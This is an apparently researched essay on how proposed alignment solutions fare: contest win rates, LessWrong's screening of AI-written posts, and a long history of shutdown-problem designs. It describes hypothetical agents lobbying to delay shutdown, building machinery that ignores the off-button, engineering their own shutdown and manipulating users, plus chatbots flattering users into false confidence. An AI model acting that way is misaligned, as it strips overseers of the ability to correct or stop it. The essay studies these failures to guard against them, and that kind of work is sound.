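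Many entries were not attempts at a full solution. If only half of the ELK proposals were, the limit would double to about 3 per cent, even before allowing for overlap. The share of full attempts may well have been lower for AI Alignment Awards, given how many of the winners offered theorems, tests or early ideas. The judges may also have missed a correct solution. That seems unlikely for ELK, where ARC had posed the problem and looked for a specific flaw in each family of proposals, but the judges of AI Alignment Awards had no precise standard to apply.

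Finally, the assumption that every entry had the same chance of solving the problem is false. Someone who has studied a problem for years presumably has a better chance than someone who heard about it from the contest announcement, so a limit that averages the two describes neither well.

### Who won

Many winners already worked on alignment. Of the six in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, two worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and two at the Foundational Research Institute, both non-profits that studied the risks of advanced AI. The organisers described the other two, Maxwell and Alex Mennen, as unaffiliated. In the second round, only Alex Zhu was unaffiliated, and he received the smallest prize. MIRI described three of that round's winners as its staff or associates.

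People without an affiliation therefore won three of the 11 prizes in these two rounds, and $5,000 of the $30,000. Their exact success rate is unknown because nobody published the losing entrants' affiliations. The lowest it could be is about 4 per cent, if unaffiliated people submitted all 66 losing entries as well as their three winning ones. To match the overall rate of 14 per cent, they would need to have submitted only about 21 of the 77 entries. That seems unlikely for a contest on a public forum, so they probably did worse than average.

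A few people also won or were credited more than once. Garrabrant won or shared a prize in three of the four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, including a first prize shared with Abram Demski in the last round. Demski and Maxwell were also credited for ELK proposals, as was Ruthenis, who later won at AI Alignment Awards. Some entrants had ties to the organisers. Alignment Research Center would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 for his ELK proposals if he had not been on its board. Perez had advised AI Alignment Awards, so the organisers divided his team's prize among the other three members.

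Affiliation is an imperfect measure of experience. After the fourth round, a commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's post observed that every winner seemed either to work on alignment full time or to have financial support that let them concentrate on it. Turner replied that when he wrote his winning entry for the third round, he was doing research on molecule design and finishing his coursework. He had developed the idea in his spare time, working perhaps five to ten hours a week for a few months. He had no alignment job, but he had put in more work than most people would for a contest.

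### Why fewer people entered

The fall from over 40 entries to ten was real, though slightly exaggerated, because for the fourth round Mowshowitz and Slepnev asked each person for a single entry instead of a list of pieces on different topics. But that round also lasted almost three times as long as the first, which should have made it easier to take part.

In the discussion of the final results, one of the organisers blamed the fall in entries on the novelty wearing off and on the prize offering too little money and prestige. He argued that nobody would do good AI safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was the stronger incentive, but that it shrank as the number of entries fell. He had himself suggested ending the prize, partly because it wasn't fun to work on a project that wasn't growing. A reader objected that a fall in entries should correct itself, since each remaining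 entrant has a better chance of winning.

The entrants' explanations had more to do with who was winning. One felt discouraged by the second round because the winning entries seemed more polished than anything he could realistically produce. Another reader stopped thinking about the prize once it seemed to reward people who would have done the same work anyway. A third estimated that a winning entry would take about a month, which he couldn't spare from his job. These accounts suggest that newcomers were more likely to drop out, and that the later rounds are a poor sample of what newcomers can do.

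The prize prompted some work that probably would not have appeared otherwise. Garrabrant said his classification had been in his drafts folder, about 20 per cent written, and would probably have stayed unfinished. One commenter on the final results said they would probably not have written an essay on their research agenda without the prize, or at least not until much later.

The organiser guessed that offering ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. The ELK prize is some evidence against this, since it paid out more than four times as much as all four rounds together, and ARC was surprised by both the number and the quality of the proposals. But the ELK prize also had a single, carefully explained problem, so the money may not be the reason it attracted good entries. ARC's aim was slightly different too. According to Karnofsky, in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the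 contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, which a contest can do well without producing a solution.

### Open calls since 2025

More recent figures come from programmes that fund proposed research. The UK's AI Security Institute launched one of these, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5 per cent of the applications. It funded 59 per cent of the shortlisted applicants, who received help with their plans and budgets.

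Harms's fund is closer to the contests in size and subject. In *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* (2026), he reports over 100 applications by the August deadline, eight grants totalling $132,000 and nine honourable mentions. The recipients include a physician, a robotics entrepreneur and an undergraduate, and many were new to the field. Harms counted this as a good sign because bringing in outsiders was one of the fund's main aims.

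The award rate of just under 8 per cent reflects the size of the budget as much as the quality of the applications. Applicants asked for about $2.5 million, and Harms had at most $150,000 to give. On his first reading, he considered about 15 per cent of applications promising and another 10 per cent very promising, so he could fund only about a third of the ones he liked. He also had an AI model, Claude, assess 93 of the applications separately, and in about 13 per cent of cases he changed his mind about whether an application was promising after reading Claude's assessment. Several winners had first sent him proposals that he more or less rejected, then submitted much better ones.

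Neither programme adds to the count of failed solutions, because applicants described work they had yet to do. Harms's fund also planned to reward research finished during 2026, with $40,000 in prizes at the end of September and at least $60,000 in December. But *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) says that researchers don't need to apply for these prizes, since Harms will look for good work himself. The list of winners therefore won't give a success rate, because there will be no list of entries to compare it with.

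## What happens to claims that arrive uninvited?

Anyone can announce a solution to an alignment problem without waiting for a contest, and many people do on LessWrong. Moderators there review every newcomer's first post or comment before publishing it, and they reject a large share after a very short look. These rejections can't be added to the contest failures, because the moderators usually haven't judged whether the idea works.

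### Screening first posts

In 2023, LessWrong's moderators announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that they would moderate more heavily, particularly newer users, who would also need a minimum score before they could vote.

Until then, moderators could either publish a weak first post and let members vote it down, which wasted readers' time, or block it out of sight, where nobody would notice if the moderators had made a mistake. *[New] Rejected Content Section* announced a compromise in which moderators still block the post but put it on a public page, usually with a reason. The author can appeal by messaging the moderators, raising the case in a monthly discussion thread or writing a separate post about it. The moderators admitted that they would make mistakes and often disagreed with each other.

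The standard reasons for rejection included beginner-level AI content, ignoring earlier discussion, muddled reasoning and an introduction that didn't make the point clear. Only muddled reasoning comes close to a judgment of the idea itself, since a correct proposal could fail to mention earlier work or take six pages to reach its main argument. One moderator advised newcomers to state their point in about three sentences, because the team had little time to evaluate each post. In a standard rejection message, the moderators say they can't thoroughly review all the AI essays and papers they receive.

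### How many claims arrive

Around July 2025, the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were claiming to have discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a chatbot. Most of the writing looked AI-generated, and the evidence was usually a chatbot playing the part of an AI that had become aware. A colleague's table showed an average closer to eight posts a day in the previous month, up from less than one a day earlier. The table left out comments, which added 80 that month and brought the total to roughly 11 a day.

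Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong administrator, gave a similar figure in a discussion after the site introduced its rules on AI writing in early 2025. He said the site received about a dozen posts a day that were obviously written by AI, and that the moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them. That is about 25 to 75 seconds per post. He invited a critic of the policy to read twelve posts from the previous twelve hours and say which had any merit.

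These numbers probably overstate how common such claims are on other forums of LessWrong's size. One reader spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post this sort of discovery, and they all suggested LessWrong.

By about March 2026, Raemon was seeing far fewer stories of awakened chatbots. More newcomers were describing months of machine-learning experiments they had run with a chatbot, such as removing parts of a model to see how its behaviour changed. These posts looked plausible at a glance, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were genuine research. Raemon did not give a new daily figure.

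Around the same time, a commenter searched the public list and found that moderators had manually rejected about 12 posts for AI writing in six months. Most rejections for AI writing were automatic, so these 12 are a small part of the total. The site had accepted 507 posts in February alone.

### A sample of ten rejections

Nobody has published the share of rejected posts that concern alignment. A copy of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from around late June 2025 shows the openings of ten rejected posts, which is enough for a very rough classification:

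| Subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 1 |
| Experiences with a chatbot, or a system built on one | 4 |
| Physics, time and consciousness | 2 |
| Society and economics | 2 |
| Unclear from the opening | 1 |

The moderators rejected seven of the ten for relying on AI writing and an eighth because they couldn't tell whether a person had written it. They marked the other two, including the post on alignment, as difficult to evaluate, with possible warning signs, and they didn't give a wrong idea as the reason in any of the ten cases.

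The sample of ten posts is little more than one day's rejections. Even if it were random, the true share of rejected posts that are about alignment could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The classification also relies on a few opening lines, and the mix has probably changed since the newer kind of post began to arrive.

### How flattery produces false confidence

Chatbots often agree with users too readily. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how this can strengthen a user's belief in an odd theory. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot repeats it back slightly more strongly, and each exchange adds to the user's confidence. Other people would object or change the subject, but someone who talks mostly to a chatbot may never hear an objection. They may also trust the chatbot more than they would trust a friend, because they think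 of a computer as impartial.

A chatbot's agreement isn't independent evidence, since it is responding to what the user wrote and seems to want. The chatbot can also write code or put a vague idea into mathematical notation, which makes the idea look more like research but no more likely to be true.

In the essay's survey, 4,156 readers reported 77 cases of apparent AI psychosis among people close to them. If each reader knew about 150 people well enough to notice, that is about one case per 8,000 people, which the essay rounds to a yearly rate of one in 10,000. The same method gave roughly the right rates for identical twins and people named Michael. Of the 60 cases described clearly enough to classify, 16 involved people with no known risk factors who had picked up strange ideas but were otherwise mostly normal.

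Those 16 most resemble the people who send LessWrong their discoveries. But the survey was about psychosis, so it would miss most people who were simply wrong about a theory. It can't be used to estimate how many mistaken breakthroughs chatbots encourage.

### Checks to run before posting

In September 2025, a LessWrong user called eggsyntax published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a guide for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. Its warning signs include a long conversation, no previous peer-reviewed work in the field, and a chatbot that praises the user or treats their doubts as further proof. Eggsyntax doesn't dismiss ideas just because AI was involved, as many scientists use it, but recommends three checks:

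1. Show the work to a leading AI model that has no memory of the earlier conversations. The suggested prompt asks whether the project is valid and novel, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether the author might have been fooled. It avoids mentioning that the work is the user's own, because models tend to be kinder to the person they are talking to. The user should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and shouldn't take any criticism back to the original chatbot, which may explain it away.
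2. State a specific hypothesis with measurable consequences, design an experiment that could prove it wrong, register the predictions publicly, and run it.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evidence, and ask politely for feedback.

Readers who tried the first check got mixed results. One reader tested it on a draft essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's opinion. Eggsyntax then planned to stop recommending Gemini. These were single trials with models that have since been replaced, so they don't show how often the check gives the right answer today.

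In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected that the second check misdescribes science. Scientists can do useful work by collecting observations, building equipment or finding a simpler theory with the same predictions as the current one. They can also propose an experiment for someone else to run. Steiner thought the guide's standards could seem designed to shut people out. Steiner would rather ask claimants whether they know the current state of the field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other researchers.

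Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the second check, replying that the guide had to be short and that readers who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them. The reply is reasonable as advice for a newcomer with a vague theory, but the second check is too narrow as a test of alignment proposals. Sam Marks's continuity proposal for ELK would have failed it because there was no experiment to run, yet ARC thought it was worth a prize. The guide exempts pure mathematics and could have made a similar exception for proposals about systems that don't exist yet. Researchers with such proposals would do better to look for a counterexample.

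Another commenter pointed out that a result can be correct and new without mattering to anyone. He suggested asking the model which researchers work on the problem and what each of them would say about the project. He also preferred to ask for earlier work on the same idea rather than whether the idea is novel, because models answer yes too often.

### The rules on AI-written text

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) allowed established members to use AI as a writing assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word post. First-time writers couldn't use any AI-written text.

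LessWrong replaced most of these rules in March 2026 with the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. If an AI model wrote or substantially edited a passage, the author must put it in a labelled block, even if a person revised it afterwards. Authors don't have to label light AI editing, code or ideas developed with AI help, as long as they do the writing themselves. Software rejects posts if their unlabelled text scores too high on an AI-writing detector. The moderators lowered the score that triggers a rejection and extended the check to established members.

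The change makes little difference to newcomers. The moderators say they are unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly labelled AI text, and the older policy page still bars first-time writers from using any.

The moderators mainly argue that readers want to know what the author believes. If an AI model wrote a confident sentence, the author may be unable to explain the confidence. This matters for a claimed solution because a critic looking for a counterexample needs someone who can say exactly what the proposal assumes.

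Some experienced researchers worried that the new rules would cover their own work. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He thought he would have to label several of his widely read posts as AI-written. Habryka replied that the posts were fine, and another moderator said the detector wouldn't have flagged any of them. Authors can also ask the moderators for an exemption before they publish, but a newcomer, with no record of good posts, would find it harder to persuade them.

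A critic of the plan to label AI text argued that it would discourage people from automating alignment research. A moderator replied that current models couldn't do such research, at least not cheaply enough to be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues' experiment has since weakened that reply, at least for measurable failures. But their agents could see how each method scored, while a newcomer with a chatbot often has only the chatbot's opinion.

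### What the screen might miss

Rejecting a sound idea does limited harm if its author writes a clearer version or publishes it elsewhere, but more if the author gives up. The moderators argue that newcomers should be less afraid to post, since private feedback is less painful than many public downvotes. Someone rejected for AI writing may learn nothing about whether the idea was any good, and the detector can presumably be wrong. One LessWrong user reported being rejected for AI writing despite having used none, although nobody else can verify this.

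Reading every post carefully would take the moderators many hours a day, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a new claim is to be right. Knowing how many good ideas they turn away would help them decide, but no one appears to have audited the rejections, even though the list is public.

An audit would need a random sample of rejected posts, including those that software rejected. Someone would have to rewrite each proposal as a short, plain summary, so that its style didn't influence the assessors, and mix in summaries of first posts that the moderators had accepted. The assessors should know the relevant problem well and not know which posts had been rejected. They would also need a standard chosen in advance, such as ARC's question of whether a proposal requires a new counterexample. At least two people should assess each summary, since even careful readers can change their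 minds after a second opinion, as Max Harms did with some grant applications.

The audit would also have to be fairly large. If one in 100 rejected alignment posts contained a sound and useful idea, the auditors would need to read about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only a tenth of rejected posts concern alignment, they would have to sort through about 3,000 rejected posts to find those 300, or about a year's worth at eight a day.

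Auditing 300 rejected alignment posts, with two assessors each spending an hour on every post, would cost $90,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. That is more than AI Alignment Awards paid out in main prizes. Auditing 100 posts would cost $30,000, but even if the assessors found no good ideas, up to 3 per cent of rejected alignment posts could still contain one.

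## What became of individual proposals for the shutdown problem?

Contest judges and forum moderators reach a verdict within months at most, but a serious proposal can take years to fail, and its author may repair it in the meantime. The shutdown problem is useful for tracking proposals over a longer period because people have worked on it since at least 2010, and because proposals can be judged against a fixed standard, the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015.

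### Armstrong's utility indifference

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a five-page report called *Utility indifference*. He imagined someone ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint that it was turning against people. A clever AI could respond by seizing the explosives or the person. But if the AI valued being destroyed exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so.

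A designer could try to set these two values equal by hand. That requires knowing how much the AI expects to gain by turning against people, and a designer who knew that could simply set the gain to zero. Armstrong's method makes the values equal without anyone having to know them. Let *u* be the AI's original score for a possible course of events, and let *X* be an event with two outcomes, where *X* = 1 means that the explosives go off. The new score, *v*, is:

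*v* = *u* if *X* = 0

*v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀) if *X* = 1

*E* is the set of all courses of events with the same history up to *X*. *U*(*E*₁) is the average original score among those where the explosives go off, and *U*(*E*₀) is the average among those where they don't. The correction term subtracts *U*(*E*₁) and adds *U*(*E*₀).

The same formula works for a shutdown button. Suppose an agent that stays on will score 12 or 4, with equal chances, for an average of 8. If someone shuts it down, it will score 3 or 1, depending on how much of its work survives, for an average of 2. With a 20 per cent chance of shutdown, the agent expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, and it could raise this to 8 by disabling the button. The correction adds −2 + 8 = 6 to each shutdown score, making them 9 and 7. These also average 8, so the agent expects 8 whatever the chance of shutdown.

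Armstrong proved that an agent with the corrected score makes the same decisions before *X* no matter how likely *X* is. He did not claim to have solved the problem of controlling an AI. He thought *X* should be something like a quantum measurement, partly because an AI that became certain of the outcome in advance might have to divide zero by zero. He also warned that an AI able to rewrite its own goals might undermine the correction.

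The report was not widely known at first. The LessWrong post *utility indifference 2010 by fhi researcher* pointed out that nobody on the site had yet linked to the report. But it did reach the people working on the problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a study of corrigibility by three MIRI researchers and Armstrong. Armstrong thus helped write the most detailed criticism of his own idea.

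### The failures found in 2015

Soares and colleagues first considered giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. They showed that an agent will work to prevent shutdown if the reward is too low and to cause it if the reward is too high. Even a well-chosen reward could become wrong later, for example if the agent won the lottery and so had more to lose by shutting down.

They therefore tried a version of Armstrong's correction that is recalculated for each action. The agent acts, someone either presses the button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, it receives its normal score, *N*. If somebody does, it receives a shutdown score, *S*, plus a correction that depends on its first action, *a*:

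*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

E is the expected value. Whatever the agent does first, it expects the same total whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. It will therefore shut down when the button is pressed and won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

The first failure concerns the condition that an agent's successors must also obey the button. In an example from the paper, an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and the software can either obey or ignore the shutdown button. Suppose that making it obey lowers the agent's normal score by 1 point, and that machinery which ignores the button does 1,000 points of damage after someone presses it.

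| | Software that ignores the button | Software that obeys the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score | 100 | 99 |
| Shutdown score | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction | 1,100 | 99 |
| Total after a press | 100 | 99 |

The agent expects 100 points from the dangerous software and 99 from the safe software, whether or not the button is pressed, so it chooses the dangerous software. It would make the same choice if the damage were a million points, because the correction adds back all the lost points.

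The second failure is that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it receives 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal score given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 points after a press, so it builds the arm to get 10 points either way.

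The arm is harmless, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to gamble wildly and arrange its own shutdown whenever the gambles fail. If the agent can't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news so that people press it. Armstrong's original analysis avoided this case by assuming that nothing beforehand affected the event.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the news problem. They considered the successor problem harder because the refund is central to indifference. They noted that Armstrong's own version avoided it but made agents behave as if they held false beliefs, which could lead them to take bad bets. They added that nobody had defined shutdown for an agent in the middle of a large project. An agent that stops controlling its cranes at once could endanger people nearby, while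 one that dismantles everything first must stay partly on for days.

Armstrong continued to develop the idea. An agent that learns its values from people has a motive to manipulate what they teach it, since some lessons may suit its present values better than others. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) presented an indifferent agent meant to avoid this motive entirely. Arbital describes utility indifference as a "research avenue", which seems about right, since several people have used the idea but it does not meet the 2015 conditions by itself.

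### Holtman's safety layer

Koen Holtman made the most direct claim to have repaired it. He describes himself as a computing scientist and systems architect doing self-funded safety research, so he fits the definition of an independent researcher. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, he claimed that his agents met all five conditions and a sixth he added, which requires an agent to look after the equipment it will need to shut down properly.

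His running example is an agent in charge of a car factory that can build ten cars in each time step. The agent earns 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After six steps, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent earns 20 points a step before the press and only 10 afterwards, so it has a reason to delay the press. It can do so by building one fewer car and spending the resources on lobbying.

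In Holtman's simulation, an uncorrected agent lobbied people to delay the button press whenever it had any influence over them. When each attempt could delay the press by at least 1.5 steps, the agent postponed it for the entire 25-step simulation. Holtman then added a one-time reward for the button press, equal to what the agent could have earned under the old rewards minus what it could earn under the new ones. With ten steps left and no discounting of later rewards, those amounts would be 200 and 100 points, so the agent would receive 100. With this correction, the agent didn't lobby at any of the five levels of influence he tested, and the press came after six steps every time.

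This compensation is a form of utility indifference, so Holtman still had to deal with successor agents. He blamed part of the 2015 failure on Soares and colleagues' choice to model the agent's goals as outside the simulated world, where nothing could alter them. Holtman put the goals inside that world, which gives the agent a reason to protect them, because a successor with different goals would usually score worse by the agent's current goals.

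That alone was not enough. In one simulation, the agent knew that its electric-car line would break down after the button press unless it gave up one petrol car, and it did not give up the car. It was also indifferent between building a second factory that could be stopped and one that could not. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which an agent working under the new rewards could not earn at least 5 points. With the penalty, the agent protected the electric-car line and built the factory with a stop function.

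The penalty still would not cover a machine that makes only petrol engines, because the rewards count finished cars. Holtman argued that an advanced agent would normally have an incentive to keep control of its machines anyway, in case its plans changed, and he assumed that this would meet the condition about successors. He also needed tampering with the button to leave the agent worse off. In the simulation, an agent that lost 1 per cent of a step's production by tampering left the button alone, but one that gained 1 per cent pressed or disabled it.

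Holtman proposed using engineering to make tampering difficult. For example, a remote centre could keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, and the agent would treat any interruption as a press of the shutdown button. To fake the messages, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. This is a sensible precaution, but the 2015 conditions concern what the agent's goals give it reason to do. On that reading, Holtman proved less than he claimed, because meeting three of the five conditions depends partly on the agent's surroundings or on an expectation about how advanced agents behave.

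The mathematical proof assumes that the agent's best action always leaves its goals intact and that the rest of the world doesn't react to which goals the agent has. An improved design in an appendix doesn't need the second assumption. Holtman illustrated the limits with two imaginary animals. One is an unstoppable weasel that chews through the agent's wiring, which no design can survive. The other is a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. After Holtman added a 10,000-point penalty for changing its goals, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

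### How people answered Holtman

One LessWrong reader spent an hour or two on the paper and concluded that it did not solve corrigibility. The reader argued that the compensating reward was the same as in 2015 and that the new penalty unbalanced it, again giving the agent a reason to press its own button. Holtman replied that the penalty protected the agent's equipment and that an agent with such a reason would have lobbied in his simulations. The formulas support Holtman on this point, because he calculates the compensating reward from a normal reward that already includes the penalty, so the agent expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed. But the reader was right that the design is a version of utility indifference.

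Another researcher doubted that correction terms would be enough for systems that learn, since the developer also has to make sure that the model learns to follow the term in every situation. The researcher considered this the hardest part. Holtman's proof can't address it because his simulated agent doesn't learn. The agent knows from the start how its world works and finds the best plan by searching through every possible plan.

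Holtman thought much of the disagreement came from two meanings of corrigibility. Some people want a button that changes an agent's goals without the agent resisting, which was the subject of his paper and the one from 2015. Others want an agent that keeps learning what people prefer and accepts correction as part of that learning. He regarded these as separate safety layers and noted that the first can discourage learning, because an agent that doesn't care whether people press the button has no reason to find out why they might want to.

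Some replies to Holtman's work were hasty. One commenter, who had half an hour to spare, read about six pages before writing a long response. Holtman complained that people were attacking what they assumed such a paper must contain. Years later, after others had begun to speak of "Holtman's neglected result", he said he couldn't entirely blame people for neglecting the paper, since it was full of dense mathematics. He was more upset that they had overlooked two follow-up papers written to be easier to read.

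One follow-up was *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), and a related paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. Holtman weakened his claim in a revised version of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, where he reported that his later work included an agent that provably met all the conditions but was still less corrigible than people would want. If so, the conditions are incomplete, and proving that an agent meets them does not settle the problem. Holtman later wrote that whether corrigibility is solved depends on the meanings of "corrigibility" and "solved".

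### Thornley's incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley's winning entry to AI Alignment Awards began by examining why the problem is hard. The 2015 theorems cover agents that maximize an expected score, and Thornley proved similar results for a much wider class of agents. He considered an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone, or stop anyone from pressing it. He assumed, among other things, that the agent's preferences never go round in a circle and don't depend on which other options are available. As Thorstad explains the result, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will prevent shutdown, and one that expects to do better by shutting down will cause it.

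The agent leaves the shutdown button alone only if the two prospects are exactly equal in value, which will rarely happen. Thornley concluded that more useful agents try to influence the button in more situations. Any safe design must therefore violate at least one of the assumptions.

Thornley chose to give up completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An exactly indifferent agent would form a preference if either option improved slightly, but people often stay undecided. Someone who can't decide between a career in music and one in law, for example, will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds $50 to the salary. Thornley calls this kind of indecision a preferential gap, and he wants agents to have one between any two trajectories, or courses of action, in which shutdown comes at different times.

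Suppose an agent can collect 3 coins before an early shutdown or 9 before a late one. If it were indifferent between these, a fourth early coin would make it prefer the early shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap has no preference between 9 late coins and either 3 or 4 early ones. It still prefers 4 early coins to 3, so it has a reason to do its work well whenever shutdown comes.

To train such an agent, Thornley proposed putting it in the same environment many times and rewarding it for choosing evenly between early and late shutdown. In an invented example, each run earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier run in which the agent chose the same shutdown time. Ten late shutdowns earn about 6.5 points, while five early and five late earn about 8.2. If the agent can't remember its earlier runs, its best policy is to choose at random with equal chances, which earns 8.0 on average.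 Multiplying each reward by the share of available coins the agent collected would also teach it to be useful.

Random choice between sure outcomes doesn't determine how an agent will choose between gambles, and most real decisions are gambles. The entry therefore added two principles for choosing between gambles. Roughly, the agent compares two gambles separately for each possible time of shutdown, and prefers one if it does better at some times and no worse at any. Giving something up to prevent shutdown then looks unattractive, because it leaves the agent worse off at every possible shutdown time and only changes how likely each time is.

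Thornley listed several weaknesses. A preference against managing the news might be hard to train, the agent might lose its preferential gaps as it became more capable, and the scheme was somewhat complicated. The agent would also need separate training to look after the button and to build obedient successors. Soares, who judged the entry, wanted a shorter version that explored the consequences of giving up the standard assumptions in much more depth.

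Thornley and several colleagues later trained simple agents with a reward of this kind in small grid worlds. They reported in 2024 that the agents learned both to balance their choices and to pursue their goals effectively. This is encouraging evidence that the reward can teach the intended behaviour. But these agents have none of the abilities that make the shutdown problem hard, so the experiments can't show whether the gaps would persist as agents become more capable.

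Incomplete preferences also appear in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which presents the shutdown problem with essentially Thornley's three conditions and treats it as a game between a person and a robot. The person sends the robot both preferences and a shutdown instruction, and the robot can obey the instruction, block it or cause its own shutdown. It can also defer, an option that earlier versions of the problem usually lacked.

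### Testing the designs against Snyder's theorem

Maximilian Snyder's contest entry gives a quick way to check what a design has given up. Snyder's first requirement is that a design prefer the action with the higher expected score when the chance of shutdown is the same. The second is that it prefer an action that scores higher both with shutdown and without it. The table below shows how two designs choose between the four actions from the earlier example. The brackets give each action's score with shutdown, then its score without.

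An agent using the 2015 version of utility indifference considers only an action's score without shutdown, because the correction makes the score with shutdown equal to it. An agent whose only rule is to compare scores separately for each case has no preference between two actions if one scores higher with shutdown and the other scores higher without it.

| Comparison | Snyder's requirements | Utility indifference | Separate comparison |
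|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 11) or B (0, 10) | A, by the second | A | A |
| B (0, 10) or C (11, 1) | B, by the first | B | No preference |
| C (11, 1) or D (10, 0) | C, by the second | C | C |
| D (10, 0) or A (1, 11) | D, by the first | A | No preference |

Snyder's requirements together imply circular preferences, and both designs avoid this by violating the first requirement. The utility-indifferent agent's violation is alarming because it picks A over D, even though both carry the same 90 per cent chance of shutdown and D has a much higher expected score (9 against 2). The 2015 paper warned about this sort of bad bet. The agent with separate comparisons merely fails to prefer D to A.

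Even that failure has a downside, because an agent with no preference between an expected 9 and an expected 2 may sometimes end up with the 2. How often real tasks would present such a choice is an empirical question, and we can't learn much about it from small grid worlds. A supporter of Thornley's approach could also argue that an agent that leaves its off-switch alone is worth some loss of performance.

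### What the designs guarantee

The proposals are hard to compare because each author starts from a slightly different model. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey, then at Oxford, and Tom Everitt, then at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, put several designs into one framework. They considered a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when the user does ask.

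They defined a strong standard called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

1. Obedience: the agent, along with any others it has created, shuts down whenever the person asks.
2. Vigilance: the agent's behaviour leaves the person able and willing to ask for shutdown whenever continuing would do more harm than stopping.
3. Caution: shutting the agent down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral starting point.

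The third requirement stops an agent from making itself indispensable. Without it, an agent could take over a hospital's power supply and then obey every request to shut down, knowing nobody would dare make one. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent meeting all three requirements is beneficial, meaning the person does at least as well on average as they would at the neutral starting point.

Utility indifference removes the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown request, but it guarantees obedience only to requests that actually arise. It also works only if the agent's earlier actions have left it able to obey, which is not the case if it has built machines that ignore the button. Indifference does not ensure vigilance either, because an agent with no reason to deceive people about the button may also have no reason to tell them that something has gone wrong.

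A later design called causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to a 2016 proposal by Taylor, handles the 2015 failures better. The agent imagines one world where the person asks for shutdown and one where they don't. It adds up its scores in the two worlds and ignores its influence over which one happens. In the machinery example, the dangerous software now scores 100 − 1,000 = −900 and the safe software 99 + 0 = 99, so the agent chooses the safe one. The agent also gains nothing by building the arm that presses the button after tails. In the imagined world without a request, the coin still lands heads only half the time, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm.

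Causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. A third approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has the agent work out what the person values and then pursue it. Such an agent will obey a person whose instructions are always right. But it may override someone it considers irrational, or stick to a mistaken belief about what people want, and an off-switch matters most in those cases.

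Carey and Everitt use the chatbot to show why correctly guessing what the user wants is a weaker guarantee than obeying. A chatbot could manipulate the user into giving the wrong instruction, work out what the user really wants, and do the opposite of what the user said. It would shut down at the right times. But if the user came to care simply about being obeyed, this behaviour would leave the user worse off than shutting down would, whereas a chatbot that obeyed without manipulating the user would still do well.

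Carey and Everitt's own algorithm makes the three requirements hard limits and lets the agent pursue its task within them. If any behaviour meets the requirements, the algorithm finds one that does. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the person, so the designer would have to supply the person's true values. They admit that a designer who had those values could build an agent to maximize them directly. They suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate a plan before people approve it, or penalizing actions with large or irreversible effects.

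In 2023, Carey and Everitt concluded that no existing algorithm satisfied all the criteria from 2015. They listed Holtman's 2020 work among the papers on utility indifference, so they evidently did not accept his claim to have met every condition. Their comparison does not include Thornley's proposal, which also relies on other safeguards for vigilance. An agent can be willing to shut down while the people in charge do not know that they should ask it to.

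### New claims since 2025

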